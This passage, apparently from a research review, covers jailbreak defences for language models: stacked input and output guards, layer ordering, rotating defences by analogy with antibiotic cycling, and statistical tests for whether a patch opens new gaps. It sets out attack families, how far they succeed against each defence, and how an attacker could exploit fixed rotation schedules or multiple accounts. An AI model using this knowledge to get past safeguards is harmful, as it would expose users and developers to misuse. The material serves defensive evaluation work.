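Both models date from 2023 and have seven billion parameters, which makes them poor stand-ins for current systems. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna as their main target because it is weak. Measuring whether defences fail together requires enough failures to compare, so the method would be least informative for the developers with the best defences. The study also left out multi-turn attacks.

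### Combining guards at different stages

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from another large test. The test covered 15 defences of three kinds: input guards, changes to the prompt, and output guards. None requires retraining the main model.

The researchers began with 19 attacks on six undefended models and chose five that worked well and were of different types. They ran those five against the defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, using 100 harmful requests. They gave each attack 5 to 80 tries per request and counted a request as jailbroken if any try worked. Luo and Han then picked three stacks of defences for developers with different priorities.

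| Priority | Layers | Average cut in attack success | Change in usefulness | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two input guards, a safety reminder, three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds |
| Usefulness | Two input guards, two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| Low memory use | Two input guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

Usefulness here is how often a judge model prefers the defended model's answers to those of a reference model, averaged over three models. The smallest stack lost the most usefulness, so adding layers doesn't always reduce usefulness more than choosing different ones. But the security stack's guard models have 43 billion parameters in total, compared with about seven billion for the smallest stack.

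Stacking guards worked better than using the best single one. The best single defence, WildGuard screening prompts alone, cut attack success by an average of 79.9%. The improvement from stacking came largely from combining guards that missed different attacks. The table shows attack success rates on Vicuna for requests disguised with fixed templates and for requests disguised by a language model.

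| Defence | Disguise from a template | Disguise written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91% |
| Two input guards | 19% | 48% |
| Two output guards | 56% | 11% |
| All four | 20% | 4% |

The input guards worked better against templates, and the output guards worked better against model-written disguises. Together, they did about as well against each as the better pair did alone, or better. But against templates on Vicuna, the output guards added nothing to the input guards; the attack success rate rose from 19% to 20%, a difference of one request that is due to chance. On GPT-3.5, they lowered the rate only from 21% to 16%. The average reduction of 94.6% therefore includes attacks against which one of the two pairs did very little.

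Some layers added no protection on average. Combining the two output guards with a reminder to behave safely left the average reduction unchanged at 83.7% and lowered usefulness by nearly two more percentage points.

### When order matters

If every layer only blocks, the order doesn't change which attacks get through, because any one layer can stop an attack. The developer can therefore save money by putting the cheapest filter first. Order can matter when layers change the prompt. Luo and Han combined the safety reminder with a set of examples in which a model refuses harmful requests. Applying the reminder first cut attack success by 21.9%, while applying the examples first cut it by 30.5%. The more protective order also reduced usefulness more, by 13.9% instead of 9.7%.

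One attack on GPT-3.5 succeeded on 78% of requests when the reminder came before the examples and on 22% when it came after. On Vicuna, the same attack succeeded on almost every request in either order. A developer therefore can't assume that the best order for one model will be the best for another.

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, suggest a way to choose which defences to combine. They sort defences by whether they make a model more likely to refuse all requests or better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Safety reminders and safety training mostly make the model refuse more, while rewriting the request, or asking the model to work out the user's intention first, mostly helps it tell the two kinds of request apart. They tested 28 defences and combinations on two versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads both images and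 text.

Combining two defences that encourage refusal made the model block far more harmful requests than either did alone. In the smaller version of the model, showing it example refusals blocked 15% of harmful requests in one test, and safety training blocked 20%. Together they blocked 60%, whereas independent filters with the same individual rates would have blocked only 32%. Both defences make the same model more likely to refuse, so together they can cause a refusal when neither would alone. On a second test, whose harmless questions are easier to mistake for harmful ones, the model answered 77% of the harmless questions with both defences, compared with 95% with the examples alone and 88% with the training alone.

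The researchers recommend pairing defences of different types to better balance blocking harmful requests with answering harmless ones. In the first test, one such pair, a safety reminder and a step that analyses the user's intention, blocked 36% of harmful requests, compared with 12% and 7% for the two separately, and the model still answered 97% of harmless requests. In the second test, the balance was not obviously better, because the share of harmless questions answered fell to 86%, from at least 96% with either defence alone. Even the safer combinations left many harmful requests unblocked, and the study didn't include separate guard models.

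### Why the two 2026 studies seem to disagree

Two studies suggest that the choice of defences in a stack matters more than the number of layers. Luo and Han recommend stacks that cut attack success by 87% to 97%, while Alotaibi and Ahmed report a six-layer stack that failed on more than half of requests. The main difference is that the six-layer stack had no guard model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed included one, attack success fell from 74% to 2.3%, a 97% reduction, matching Luo and Han's best recommendation. Without it, the reduction was 23%. Luo and Han found similar reductions of 2% to 31% for prompt changes without guards.

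The two studies also use different comparisons. Luo and Han's percentages compare each stack with no defence at all, so one strong layer could account for most of the reduction. Alotaibi and Ahmed also compare each stack with its best single layer. They found that stacking added almost nothing once the guard was included, but they had only one guard. Luo and Han combined several, and their results show that a second guard can help if it catches attacks that the first one misses.

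The gap in false refusals is wider. On two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Luo and Han's stacks rejected 1.2% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts, compared with 83% in the other study. Much of that 83% probably reflects Vicuna's response to a system prompt that encourages refusal. Luo and Han's security stack also includes a safety reminder, but GPT-5.4-mini's answers were slightly more useful with that stack than without it. The two studies also used different harmless prompts, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

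The low-memory stack cut attack success on Gemini by an average of 84.8% and stopped three of the five attacks completely, but the disguises written by a language model still worked on 57% of requests. On GPT-5.4-mini, the average for the usefulness stack includes a 75% reduction, from four successful requests to one.

Another reason for caution is that Luo and Han chose their five attacks by how well they worked on undefended models. They acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at particular defences, but argue that trying every attack on every defence would have taken too many resources. The 97% therefore measures protection against attacks already in use, and an attacker who studied the stack might do much better. Alotaibi and Ahmed's search did take account of the stack, and the guard worked well against it. But the same guard let through six times as many successful attacks when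 a language model rewrote the prompts.

Neither study tried an attack designed for a stack of several guards. Alotaibi and Ahmed mention that other researchers have defeated a pipeline of safeguards, so such a stack isn't necessarily safe. Its strength would depend on how different the guards are. If a developer stacked several of the guards that Feng and colleagues fooled with refusal-like wording, every layer would share that weakness.

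## Does rotating defences help?

Developers can't always stack defences, because the stack may cost too much to run or make the model refuse too many harmless requests. They can instead use one defence at a time and keep changing it. Doctors face a similar problem when the combined side effects of several drugs would be too severe, and hospitals have tried rotating antibiotics in two ways. In cycling, a ward uses one antibiotic as its standard first treatment for weeks or months, then switches to another. In mixing, the ward gives different antibiotics to different patients over the same period.

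Antibiotic cycling is supposed to work because bacteria that have begun adapting to one drug must start again when another replaces it. CIDRAP's *Antibiotic cycling, mixing don't affect resistance, study says* (2018) mentions a comparison with crop rotation.

### Why mixing looked better on paper

Bonhoeffer, Lipsitch and Levin compared the strategies in a mathematical model in 1997. The model tracks how many people are uninfected, how many carry susceptible bacteria, and how many carry bacteria resistant to one drug or both. Under mixing, half of the infected people get each drug. Under cycling, everyone gets drug A for a while, then drug B. *Antibiotic treatment protocols revisited* (Uecker and Bonhoeffer, 2021), a later review, reports that the best strategy depended on the measure of success. Giving everyone both drugs kept the most people uninfected over a set period, but mixing did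 best when the modellers counted uninfected people only until resistance to both drugs reached 50%.

In *Ecological theory suggests that antimicrobial cycling will not reduce antimicrobial resistance* (2004), Bergstrom, Lo and Lipsitch modelled a hospital in which new patients could bring resistant bacteria with them. In this model, cycling was unlikely to reduce resistance and might even make it harder to control, while mixing worked better. Bacteria that spread from patient to patient meet a new drug more often under mixing, because under cycling the next patient is probably on the same drug.

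In a hypothetical hospital ward, ten patients carry bacteria that resist drug A and ten carry bacteria that resist drug B. The number of patients carrying a strain doubles each month if every patient gets the drug it resists, and halves if every patient gets the other drug, which kills it. Under mixing, these effects cancel out and the total stays at 20. If the ward uses only drug A for a month, the A-resistant group grows to 20 and the B-resistant group shrinks to five, for a total of 25. After three months of drug A, the total is about 81. Switching to drug B then shrinks the A-resistant group, but by that point the ward has had far more resistant infections than it would have had under mixing.

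Real drugs are rarely so symmetrical. Beardmore and Peña-Miller (2010) describe counterexamples in which resistance to one drug reduces the bacteria's fitness more than resistance to the other. In these cases, cycling at a particular speed did better than mixing (giving each drug to half the patients). They don't claim that cycling is best in general. Uecker and Bonhoeffer compared 18 modelling studies and found that combining drugs tended to do best and mixing tended to do at least as well as cycling, but no strategy was best in all circumstances.

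In some models, the hospital follows no fixed schedule and chooses a drug based on the resistance it has recently seen. *Informed Switching Strongly Decreases the Prevalence of Antibiotic Resistance in Hospital Wards* studies several versions of this strategy. According to Uecker and Bonhoeffer, the most successful version bases the choice on when the hospital last detected resistance to each drug.

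### What happened in hospitals

The most direct comparison of cycling and mixing in patients is a trial by van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues (2018), reported in *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on antibiotic resistance*. Eight intensive care units in five European countries used each strategy for nine months, in random order, with at least a month between them. The units rotated three groups of antibiotics, changing the preferred group every six weeks under cycling and with each new course of treatment under mixing.

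Once a month, the researchers swabbed every patient in the unit. They found the resistant bacteria they were tracking in 23% of 745 patients during cycling and 22% of 853 during mixing. After adjustment for differences between the units and their patients, the rate under mixing was 1.04 times the rate under cycling, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.29. The trial therefore rules out a large difference, but not a modest one in either direction.

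The units largely followed the plan. During cycling, they used each resting group half to two-thirds less than when it was the preferred group. But the three groups together made up only about 40% of the antibiotics used, so the bacteria were exposed to many other drugs throughout the trial.

Before the trial, when the units prescribed as usual, 28% of patients carried the resistant bacteria. Both strategies may have helped reduce this to 22% or 23%, but no unit continued its usual practice for comparison, so something else may have caused the fall. The researchers concluded that they couldn't recommend either strategy.

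*The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing* (van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues, 2022) later analysed seven of the units, following individual patients who had no resistant bacteria in their first sample. Of these, 7.3% acquired resistant bacteria during cycling and 5.1% during mixing, a difference that could be due to chance. The units also sampled fewer patients during mixing, so they may have missed some cases.

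Other studies compare cycling with ordinary prescribing. *The Effect of Antibiotic‐Cycling Strategy on Antibiotic‐Resistant Bacterial Infections or Colonization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) combined 12 studies from intensive care units. A risk ratio below 1 in the table means patients acquired resistant bacteria less often under cycling.

| Cycling compared with | Studies | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
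|---|---|---|---|
| Unscheduled prescribing | 8 | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.97 |
| Mixing | 4 | 1.04 | 0.81 to 1.34 |
| Either | 12 | 0.82 | 0.66 to 1.04 |

Cycling may therefore be better than having no plan. However, 10 of the 12 studies compared a unit before and after it introduced cycling, so better hygiene or a change in the patients could explain some of the benefit. *Antibiotic Cycling and Antibiotic Mixing* concludes that trial data covering nearly four million patient-days are too variable to call either strategy a success. In one hospital described in *Effects of Antibiotic Cycling Policy*, cases of MRSA, a resistant form of *Staphylococcus aureus*, rose during cycling and fell again when the standard policy returned. The German Society for Infectious Diseases' guideline, *Strategies to enhance rational use of antibiotics in hospital*, advises against scheduled cycling to reverse resistance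 but notes some evidence that a balanced use of different drugs can limit it.

### Hospitals in a plastic plate

Angst, Tepekule and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing treatment strategies to reduce antibiotic resistance*, simulated hospitals in the lab. Each hospital had 94 patients, each represented by a small well of growth medium that was either sterile or contained *E. coli*. Every day, a robot moved a little liquid from each well to a fresh one containing that day's drug, replaced a fifth of the patients with new ones, and carried bacteria between wells to imitate infection. The *E. coli* mutated about 100 times as fast as normal, which gave resistance more chances to appear.

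The researchers tested each of six strategies in four hospitals: no treatment, nalidixic acid alone, streptomycin alone, both together, cycling every two days, and mixing. When no new patients brought resistant bacteria, giving both drugs together cleared every infection. Cycling and mixing produced similar levels of resistance, and less than either drug alone. Both also worked better than the researchers' model predicted from the single-drug results.

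The combination was still the best strategy when some new patients carried bacteria resistant to one of the drugs. In another version, 5% of new patients carried bacteria resistant to both. The combination then lost its clear advantage over cycling and mixing, and resistance to both drugs became common under every strategy. A developer has the same problem when a jailbreak already gets past every available defence, because no schedule for using those defences will stop it.

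### Switching faster

Hospitals may have rotated antibiotics too slowly to exploit collateral sensitivity. *Identification of antibiotic pairs that evade concurrent resistance* suggests that many cycles lasted longer than a patient's stay, so no single population of bacteria faced both drugs. It also suggests that the trials may have used drug pairs with too little collateral sensitivity.

In a laboratory experiment described in *Alternating antibiotic treatments constrain evolutionary paths to multidrug resistance*, Kim, Lieberman and Kishony (2014) grew 120 populations of *S. aureus* for 22 days. They treated each population with one drug, two drugs together, or two drugs alternated daily, and raised the doses as the bacteria adapted. For a fair comparison, they measured resistance after 11 days of exposure to each drug.

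| Drugs alternated | Slower resistance to | Reduction in rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trimethoprim and neomycin | Trimethoprim | 41% |
| Neomycin and ciprofloxacin | Ciprofloxacin | 54% |
| Trimethoprim and ciprofloxacin | Trimethoprim | 40% |

In each pair, alternating the drugs slowed resistance to only one of them. Alternating trimethoprim and ciprofloxacin worked as well as giving both at once, but alternating trimethoprim and neomycin was clearly worse than giving both at once. *Time-programmable drug dosing* reports a stronger effect, with some alternations completely preventing resistance to one of the two drugs.

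To find the reason, Kim and colleagues collected at least 40 newly resistant mutants for each drug and tested them against the other two. Most of the trimethoprim-resistant mutants had become more sensitive to ciprofloxacin, but the reverse was not true. This fits the result in the table, because a mutant that did well on trimethoprim days would do badly on ciprofloxacin days. In five of six cases, the mutants' average change in sensitivity to the other drug correctly indicated whether alternation would slow resistance.

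Collateral sensitivity isn't the whole explanation. Brepoels, Appermans and colleagues (2022), in *Antibiotic Cycling Affects Resistance Evolution Independently of Collateral Sensitivity*, bred *Salmonella* in cefotaxime for 66 days, then switched each population to a second drug at 1.5 times that drug's minimum inhibitory concentration for that population. A population that had become more sensitive therefore got a smaller dose, which cancelled out the collateral sensitivity. If collateral sensitivity were the only factor, these populations should have adapted as often as controls that had never been exposed to cefotaxime.

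Bacterial populations previously exposed to cefotaxime adapted more often than the controls to ampicillin and tetracycline, and less often to chloramphenicol, ciprofloxacin and kanamycin. The first drug had changed both how sensitive the bacteria were when the drugs were switched and how easily they could evolve further. Similarly, a developer who checks only whether a jailbreak that beats one defence fails against the next won't learn how much work an attacker would need to adapt it.

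### Two defences, one at a time

Computer security has a form of rotation called moving-target defence, in which the defender keeps changing the system so that what an attacker learns about it soon goes out of date. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes two versions for language models. The system can pick one of several models at random to answer each query, or it can vary a single model's parameters or internal representations. A random choice for each query resembles mixing, while switching every user to a new defence on a schedule resembles cycling.

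Suppose defence 1 stops only jailbreak family A, and defence 2 stops only family B. Stacked, they stop both. If the system picks one at random for each query, an attack from family A gets through whenever defence 2 is active, which is half the time. The same is true of family B when defence 1 is active. The chance of at least one success in n independent tries is:

1 − (1/2)ⁿ

With five tries, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 31/32, or about 97%. If the defences rotate on a fixed schedule, the attacker can do better by waiting. For example, if defence 2 is active on Tuesdays, an attacker with a jailbreak from family A can save it for Tuesday. An attacker with a jailbreak from each family doesn't have to wait, and the table shows how often this attacker succeeds.

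| Arrangement | One try | Five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 alone | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed schedule, known to the attacker | 100% | 100% |
| Random choice for each query | 50% | 97% |
| Both defences stacked | 0% | 0% |

The even odds matter because, if the system used defence 1 for 70% of queries, attacks from family B would succeed 70% of the time, and the attacker would choose B.

The system could also assign each user one defence permanently. A user assigned defence 1 would then gain nothing by repeating an attack from family A. But an attacker with attacks from both families would need at most two tries, and an attacker with only one family could open another account and hope to be assigned a different defence.

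Random choice helps more when attackers are penalised for failed attempts. If the developer closes an account after its first blocked attack, the attacker in the table succeeds with only half of their accounts. Against defence 1 alone, the same attacker would never be blocked and so would never lose an account. This may not be enough protection when a single answer could do grave harm, since an attacker with five accounts again has a 97% chance of getting at least one answer.

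Rotation also loses much of the advantage it has in biology, because a human attacker can keep a separate jailbreak for each defence.

### How much would random choice gain?

Researchers have published few tests of rotating jailbreak defences, and even fewer against attackers who adapt to the rotation. The closest evidence is on defences that use randomness internally, such as a majority vote over randomly altered copies of a prompt. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna, that vote helped only a little against an attack that adapted to it.

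Their results for single safeguards also allow a rough estimate of how well choosing a safeguard at random would work. The guard model worked better against evolved prompts, and the system prompt that encourages refusal worked better against prompts rewritten by a language model. Suppose the system picks one of the two for each harmful request and keeps it throughout the attack. The attack's expected success rate is then the average of its success rates against the two safeguards, weighted by how often the system picks each.

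| Safeguard | Evolved prompts | Rewritten prompts | Attacker's better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model always | 3% | 19% | 19% |
| Each half the time | 39% | 13% | 39% |
| Guard model 81% of the time | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| System prompt always | 75% | 7% | 75% |

An even split would be a serious mistake, because it would often replace a strong defence with a weak one. At the best odds, the attacker's success rate would fall from 19% to 16.7%, or about two fewer successes per 100 requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 300 attempts for each combination, too few to measure such a small gain reliably. The developer would also need to know the success rates in advance, and a new attack could change the best odds.

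A better argument for rotation is that it limits false refusals. Choosing randomly between two defences won't, on average, lead to more refusals of harmless requests than using the stricter one alone. Stacked defences can add to each other's refusals, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards did.

### A target that won't stay still

The strongest case for choosing a defence at random is that it slows attackers who search for a jailbreak by trial and error. They need to know whether each change to a prompt helped. In the two-defence example, a prompt that beats only one defence gets through half the time, so a single success doesn't show whether it beats both. A patient attacker can still find out by repeating the test, since a prompt that beats only one defence will pass five times in a row only about 3% of the time. But repeating tests makes the search slower and takes more queries.

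Changing defences on a schedule could also limit probing, since what attackers learn one week may not apply the next. That benefit fades if the same few defences keep returning, because attackers can save what they learned. A developer might gain more by holding a defence back until it is needed, since nobody can probe a defence that isn't in use. Updating a filter after a new attack has a similar advantage, because attackers have not yet studied the new version.

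Work on image classifiers offers some theoretical support for rotating defences. In *Randomization Matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treat attack and defence as a game and prove that, under mild conditions on the data, a classifier that makes random choices can outperform any fixed one. Their randomised method also did considerably better than standard adversarial training in experiments.

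Rotating defences can help even if an attacker can beat each one alone. Suppose an attacker can shift an image slightly left or right, but not both. One classifier fails on left shifts and another fails on right shifts, so the attacker always wins against either one alone. If the system picks one of the two at random after the attacker has chosen a shift, the attacker wins only half the time.

The same case shows how a test can go wrong. Many attacks on classifiers calculate which small change would increase the error most, then make that change. If an attack averages this calculation over the two classifiers, the leftward and rightward changes cancel out. The attack then leaves the image where it is and fails every time, even though moving it in either direction would have worked half the time.

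Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that standard tests had made random combinations of classifiers look safer than they were. They designed an attack for these combinations and tried it on several kinds of network and image dataset. The combinations were more vulnerable than a single classifier with ordinary adversarial training. This is consistent with Pinot and colleagues' proof that some randomised classifier can beat a given fixed one, because the proof doesn't show that a particular method will find it.

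Jailbreak testers could easily make the same mistake. If they tried each prompt once against a randomly chosen defence, they would record failures for many prompts that would work on the second or third try. Testers who let an attack program improve its prompts should also let it repeat each one, because a single failure may be due to the defence chosen rather than a bad prompt.

### When defences can't run together

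Some defences can't be stacked on every query. Two versions of a model with different safety training, for example, would each have to write a separate answer, which takes roughly twice the computation. Mia and colleagues note that many jailbreak defences require substantially more computation, either in training or whenever the model answers, and some need several rounds of it for a single prompt. Rotation lets the developer run one defence at a time. Keeping several models available still costs money, however, and the 2024 survey lists the added computation among the drawbacks of moving-target defence. It also notes that different models may produce the same results, in which case switching between them adds little.

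A guard that uses little compute could screen every query while a more compute-intensive check runs on a random sample. If the second check covers 10% of queries and flags every harmful one among them, a single harmful request has a 90% chance of escaping it. But somebody who sends 20 harmful requests has an 88% chance of being caught at least once. Random checks therefore suit misuse that takes many requests, provided the developer acts on the results.

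## How can a developer find out whether a patch has opened a new gap?

To show that a patch has caused a weakness, a developer has to find a family of jailbreaks that succeeds more often after the patch, then rule out chance, the effects of extra training and errors in judging the answers. None of the studies described so far did all of this for a jailbreak patch, but each step has a precedent, so a developer could build the full test from existing methods.

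### Which versions to compare

The developer needs at least three versions of the model: the original, the patched version, and a control that received the same amount of fine-tuning on harmless text, like the controls in Meng and colleagues' study. The developer should test all three on the same prompts with the same settings.

| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Original and patched | Whether a family's success rate rose or was already high |
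| Patched and control | Whether the patch's content caused the rise or any further training would have |
| Original and itself, run twice | How large a difference the test reports when nothing has changed |
| Several training runs of the patch | Whether the method tends to cause the weakness or one run happened to |

Running the original twice is a null test, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also uses. The test takes little effort and would have been useful in Pratap and colleagues' study, where attacks succeeded less often with a filter in place, even though it flagged nothing.

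Repeated training runs matter because the same patch may turn out differently each time. If retraining typically moves the success rate of cipher attacks by three percentage points in either direction, the measured difference between one patched model and one control will typically be off by about four points, however many prompts the developer uses. Averaging five of each reduces the typical error to about two points.

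The developer should also test every version of the model on harmless questions, including some written in the style of each attack. Otherwise, blanket refusal could be mistaken for protection that carries over to other attacks, or could hide a weakness the patch created. For example, a patch might make a model worse at recognising harmful requests written in cipher but more likely to refuse anything odd. The weakness would then appear only when the developer later fixed the over-refusal.

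### Which attacks to run

The test should cover the jailbreak family that the patch targets, the other known families, and a few that the developer kept out of the patch's design and training data.

The way the developer collects the prompts can decide the result. If they are ciphers that worked on the original model, nearly all succeed before the patch, so the success rate can hardly rise afterward. Prompts found by attacking the patched model have the opposite bias. The developer should therefore search for prompts against each version separately, with equal effort, and then run every set on every version. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a check of this kind on their majority vote, most of an apparent weakness disappeared.

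The searches against each version show how well an adaptive attacker would do, while running identical prompts shows how the model itself has changed.

A developer needs to test each version of the model with the same number of tries per request, because more tries make at least one success more likely. In Luo and Han's tests on Vicuna, harmful requests with no jailbreak succeeded 58% of the time within five tries and 98% within 80. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise a published comparison in which one attack got 392 answers per request and the other got one. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

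Developers should measure how often jailbreaks succeed over many tries as well as on a single try. When Chouldechova and colleagues made a model's answers more random, the single-try success rate stayed near 20% for most settings, but the success rate over 49 tries rose because many requests went from almost no chance of working to a small one.

A patch could have the same effect. Suppose that before the patch, 20 of 100 requests always work and the rest never do, and that after it, every request works on 20% of tries. The single-try success rate is 20% in both cases, but an attacker who tries each request 20 times would succeed on about 99 of them after the patch, compared with 20 before.

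### How many prompts

Suppose a patch doubles the success rate of cipher attacks from 5% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, the developer needs this many prompts for each version:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. The result is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 prompts.

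If the developer makes one such comparison for each of 20 attacks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 64%, assuming the comparisons are independent. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% risk by 20, which raises z₁ to 3.02 and the number of prompts to about 820 for each version. Such corrections can change a study's conclusions. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction.

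Many of the studies described earlier used about 100 prompts per attack. At that sample size, and without correction, an attack's success rate has to rise from 5% to about 17% before a test has an 80% chance of detecting the change. A finding of no significant change is therefore weak evidence that the patch opened no new gap. If an attack succeeds on 5 of 100 prompts both before and after a patch, the 95% confidence interval still includes a rise of up to about six percentage points. With 820 prompts and the same success rate, it includes a rise of up to about two. A developer can decide in advance how large a rise would be acceptable, then run enough prompts to rule out anything larger.

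A change in an attack's success rate takes far more prompts to detect when successes are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts for each version. A test using AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect that fall less than a quarter of the time. An attack that never succeeds in the test may still work occasionally. If its true success rate were 1%, a test would need 299 independent prompts to bring the chance of seeing no successes below 5%.

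### Using the same prompts twice

The formula above assumes separate prompts for each version. Using the same prompts is more efficient, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains. Some prompts are more likely to work than others on both versions, and comparing each prompt with itself removes that shared variation:

variance of the difference = variance before + variance after − 2 × covariance

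The covariance measures how far the same prompts tend to succeed on both versions. In this invented example, attacks succeed on 22 of 430 prompts before a patch and 43 afterwards:

| | Succeeds after | Fails after |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds before | 17 | 5 |
| Fails before | 26 | 382 |

Only the 31 prompts whose result changed are informative. If the patch had no effect, they should split about evenly between new successes and new failures. A split as uneven as 26 to 5 would occur by chance about once in 5,000 tests, well below the threshold of one in 400 for 20 comparisons. If the developer ignored the pairing and compared 22 successes with 43, the chance would be a little under one in 100, which is above the threshold.

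This method is called McNemar's test. If a patch makes 6% of prompts start working and 1% stop, the developer needs about 215 prompts instead of 430, or about 410 instead of 820 after the correction. The test doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed if a prompt's success before the patch is unrelated to its success afterwards.

Pairing also shows which prompts to retest. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) reports that, out of 1,050 attacks on AI agents, a defence blocked 385 that had succeeded without it, while 11 that had failed without it now succeeded. Those 11 might reflect a side effect of the defence or just randomness in the agents' behaviour. Rerunning them several times with and without the defence would help tell which.

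Collecting several answers to each prompt also reduces random variation. In one of Miller's examples, going from one answer to four halves the variance, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining pairing with repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller.

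However, 20 disguises of one harmful request provide less evidence than 20 unrelated requests. Miller found that treating related questions as independent can make results look up to three times as precise as they are. The calculation should therefore group each request with its variants.

### When the judge is wrong

Most studies use an automated judge, often another language model, to decide whether an answer is harmful. If the judge catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then on average:

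measured success rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can look different. Attacks succeed against both systems 50% of the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

The judge's errors could also distort a comparison of a model before and after a patch. Suppose the true success rate of cipher attacks stays at 5%, and the judge always catches 90% of harmful answers. The original model refuses in one short sentence, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its harmless answers. The patched model explains why each request is dangerous, and the judge wrongly flags 6% of its harmless answers. The measured success rate rises from 5.5% to 10.2%, although the model is no weaker. Testing more prompts would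 only make the false increase look more certain.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found a real disagreement of this size. They used GCG suffixes to attack two models with 520 harmful requests each, then gave the same answers to eight automated judges. These are the success rates according to one human and two of the judges:

| Who judged the answers | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
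|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

If these two models had been one model before and after a patch, the HarmBench classifier would have indicated an improvement, while OpenAI's tool would have indicated a new weakness. The classifier missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and reviews. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the human considered harmless, nearly all of which were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The human labels came from one person and may also contain errors, but the other six judges also scored the two models within a point of each other.

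A crude judge can overstate how often attacks succeed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating plain harmful requests seemed to succeed 100% of the time when the judge checked only for refusal phrases, and 50% of the time with a better judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 answers from four models. When the researchers balanced the harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. This is partly because the researchers labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which leaves out the easy refusals. The study didn't include defended models, but the researchers warn that circuit breakers could make judging even harder because they can turn harmful answers into garbled text.

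Giving an attack more tries also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as successful attacks, and its mistakes are independent, 50 refusals of the same request will produce at least one false success about 40% of the time. In the study's main example, one attack that relies on many tries had the highest success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false successes. Using several judges isn't a reliable remedy, because they sometimes gave the same wrong answer.

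A developer can correct for these errors by having people label a sample of answers from each version and family, without knowing which version wrote them. Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

This works only if the sample is large enough to estimate f well. In the invented example, the difference between 1% and 6% is five answers in 100. When attacks rarely succeed, checking every flagged answer by hand may be easier. At measured rates of 5% to 10%, 430 prompts produce only about 20 to 45 flagged answers. People would still need to check a sample of the unflagged answers for successes that the judge missed.

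### Would the next model react the same way?

A careful test can establish a side effect in one model, but the next model may have different weaknesses even if the developer trains it the same way. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models, each with a billion parameters. The models came from 25 collections of data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The researchers call these collections recipes. For each recipe, they pretrained three models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order.

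Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. The researchers recorded how often each prompt got an answer other than a refusal, then calculated how strongly these rates correlated between pairs of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models' rates rose and fell together perfectly from prompt to prompt. The researchers corrected the correlations for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

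| What two models have in common | Correlation | Reliable prompts that are also reliable on the other model | Leads of 10 to 20 points that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A prompt counts as reliable here if it avoids a refusal at least nine times in ten. The last column compares attack templates, ready-made texts that can carry different harmful requests. If one template beats another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reverses about a quarter of the time on a model from another pretraining run. The best of 91 templates stayed the best in 67% of pairs after new safety training, but in 27% after a new pretraining run. Some of these changes are noise, since each template had only 5 to 24 prompts.

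The correlations fell in the same order for all 25 recipes. The gap between new safety training and a new pretraining run also appeared in smaller models, and on one recipe it persisted when the researchers used different safety data. Even repeating a pretraining run with the same starting weights and data order gave a correlation of only 0.844. Tiny differences in how the hardware does calculations can apparently change which jailbreaks work.

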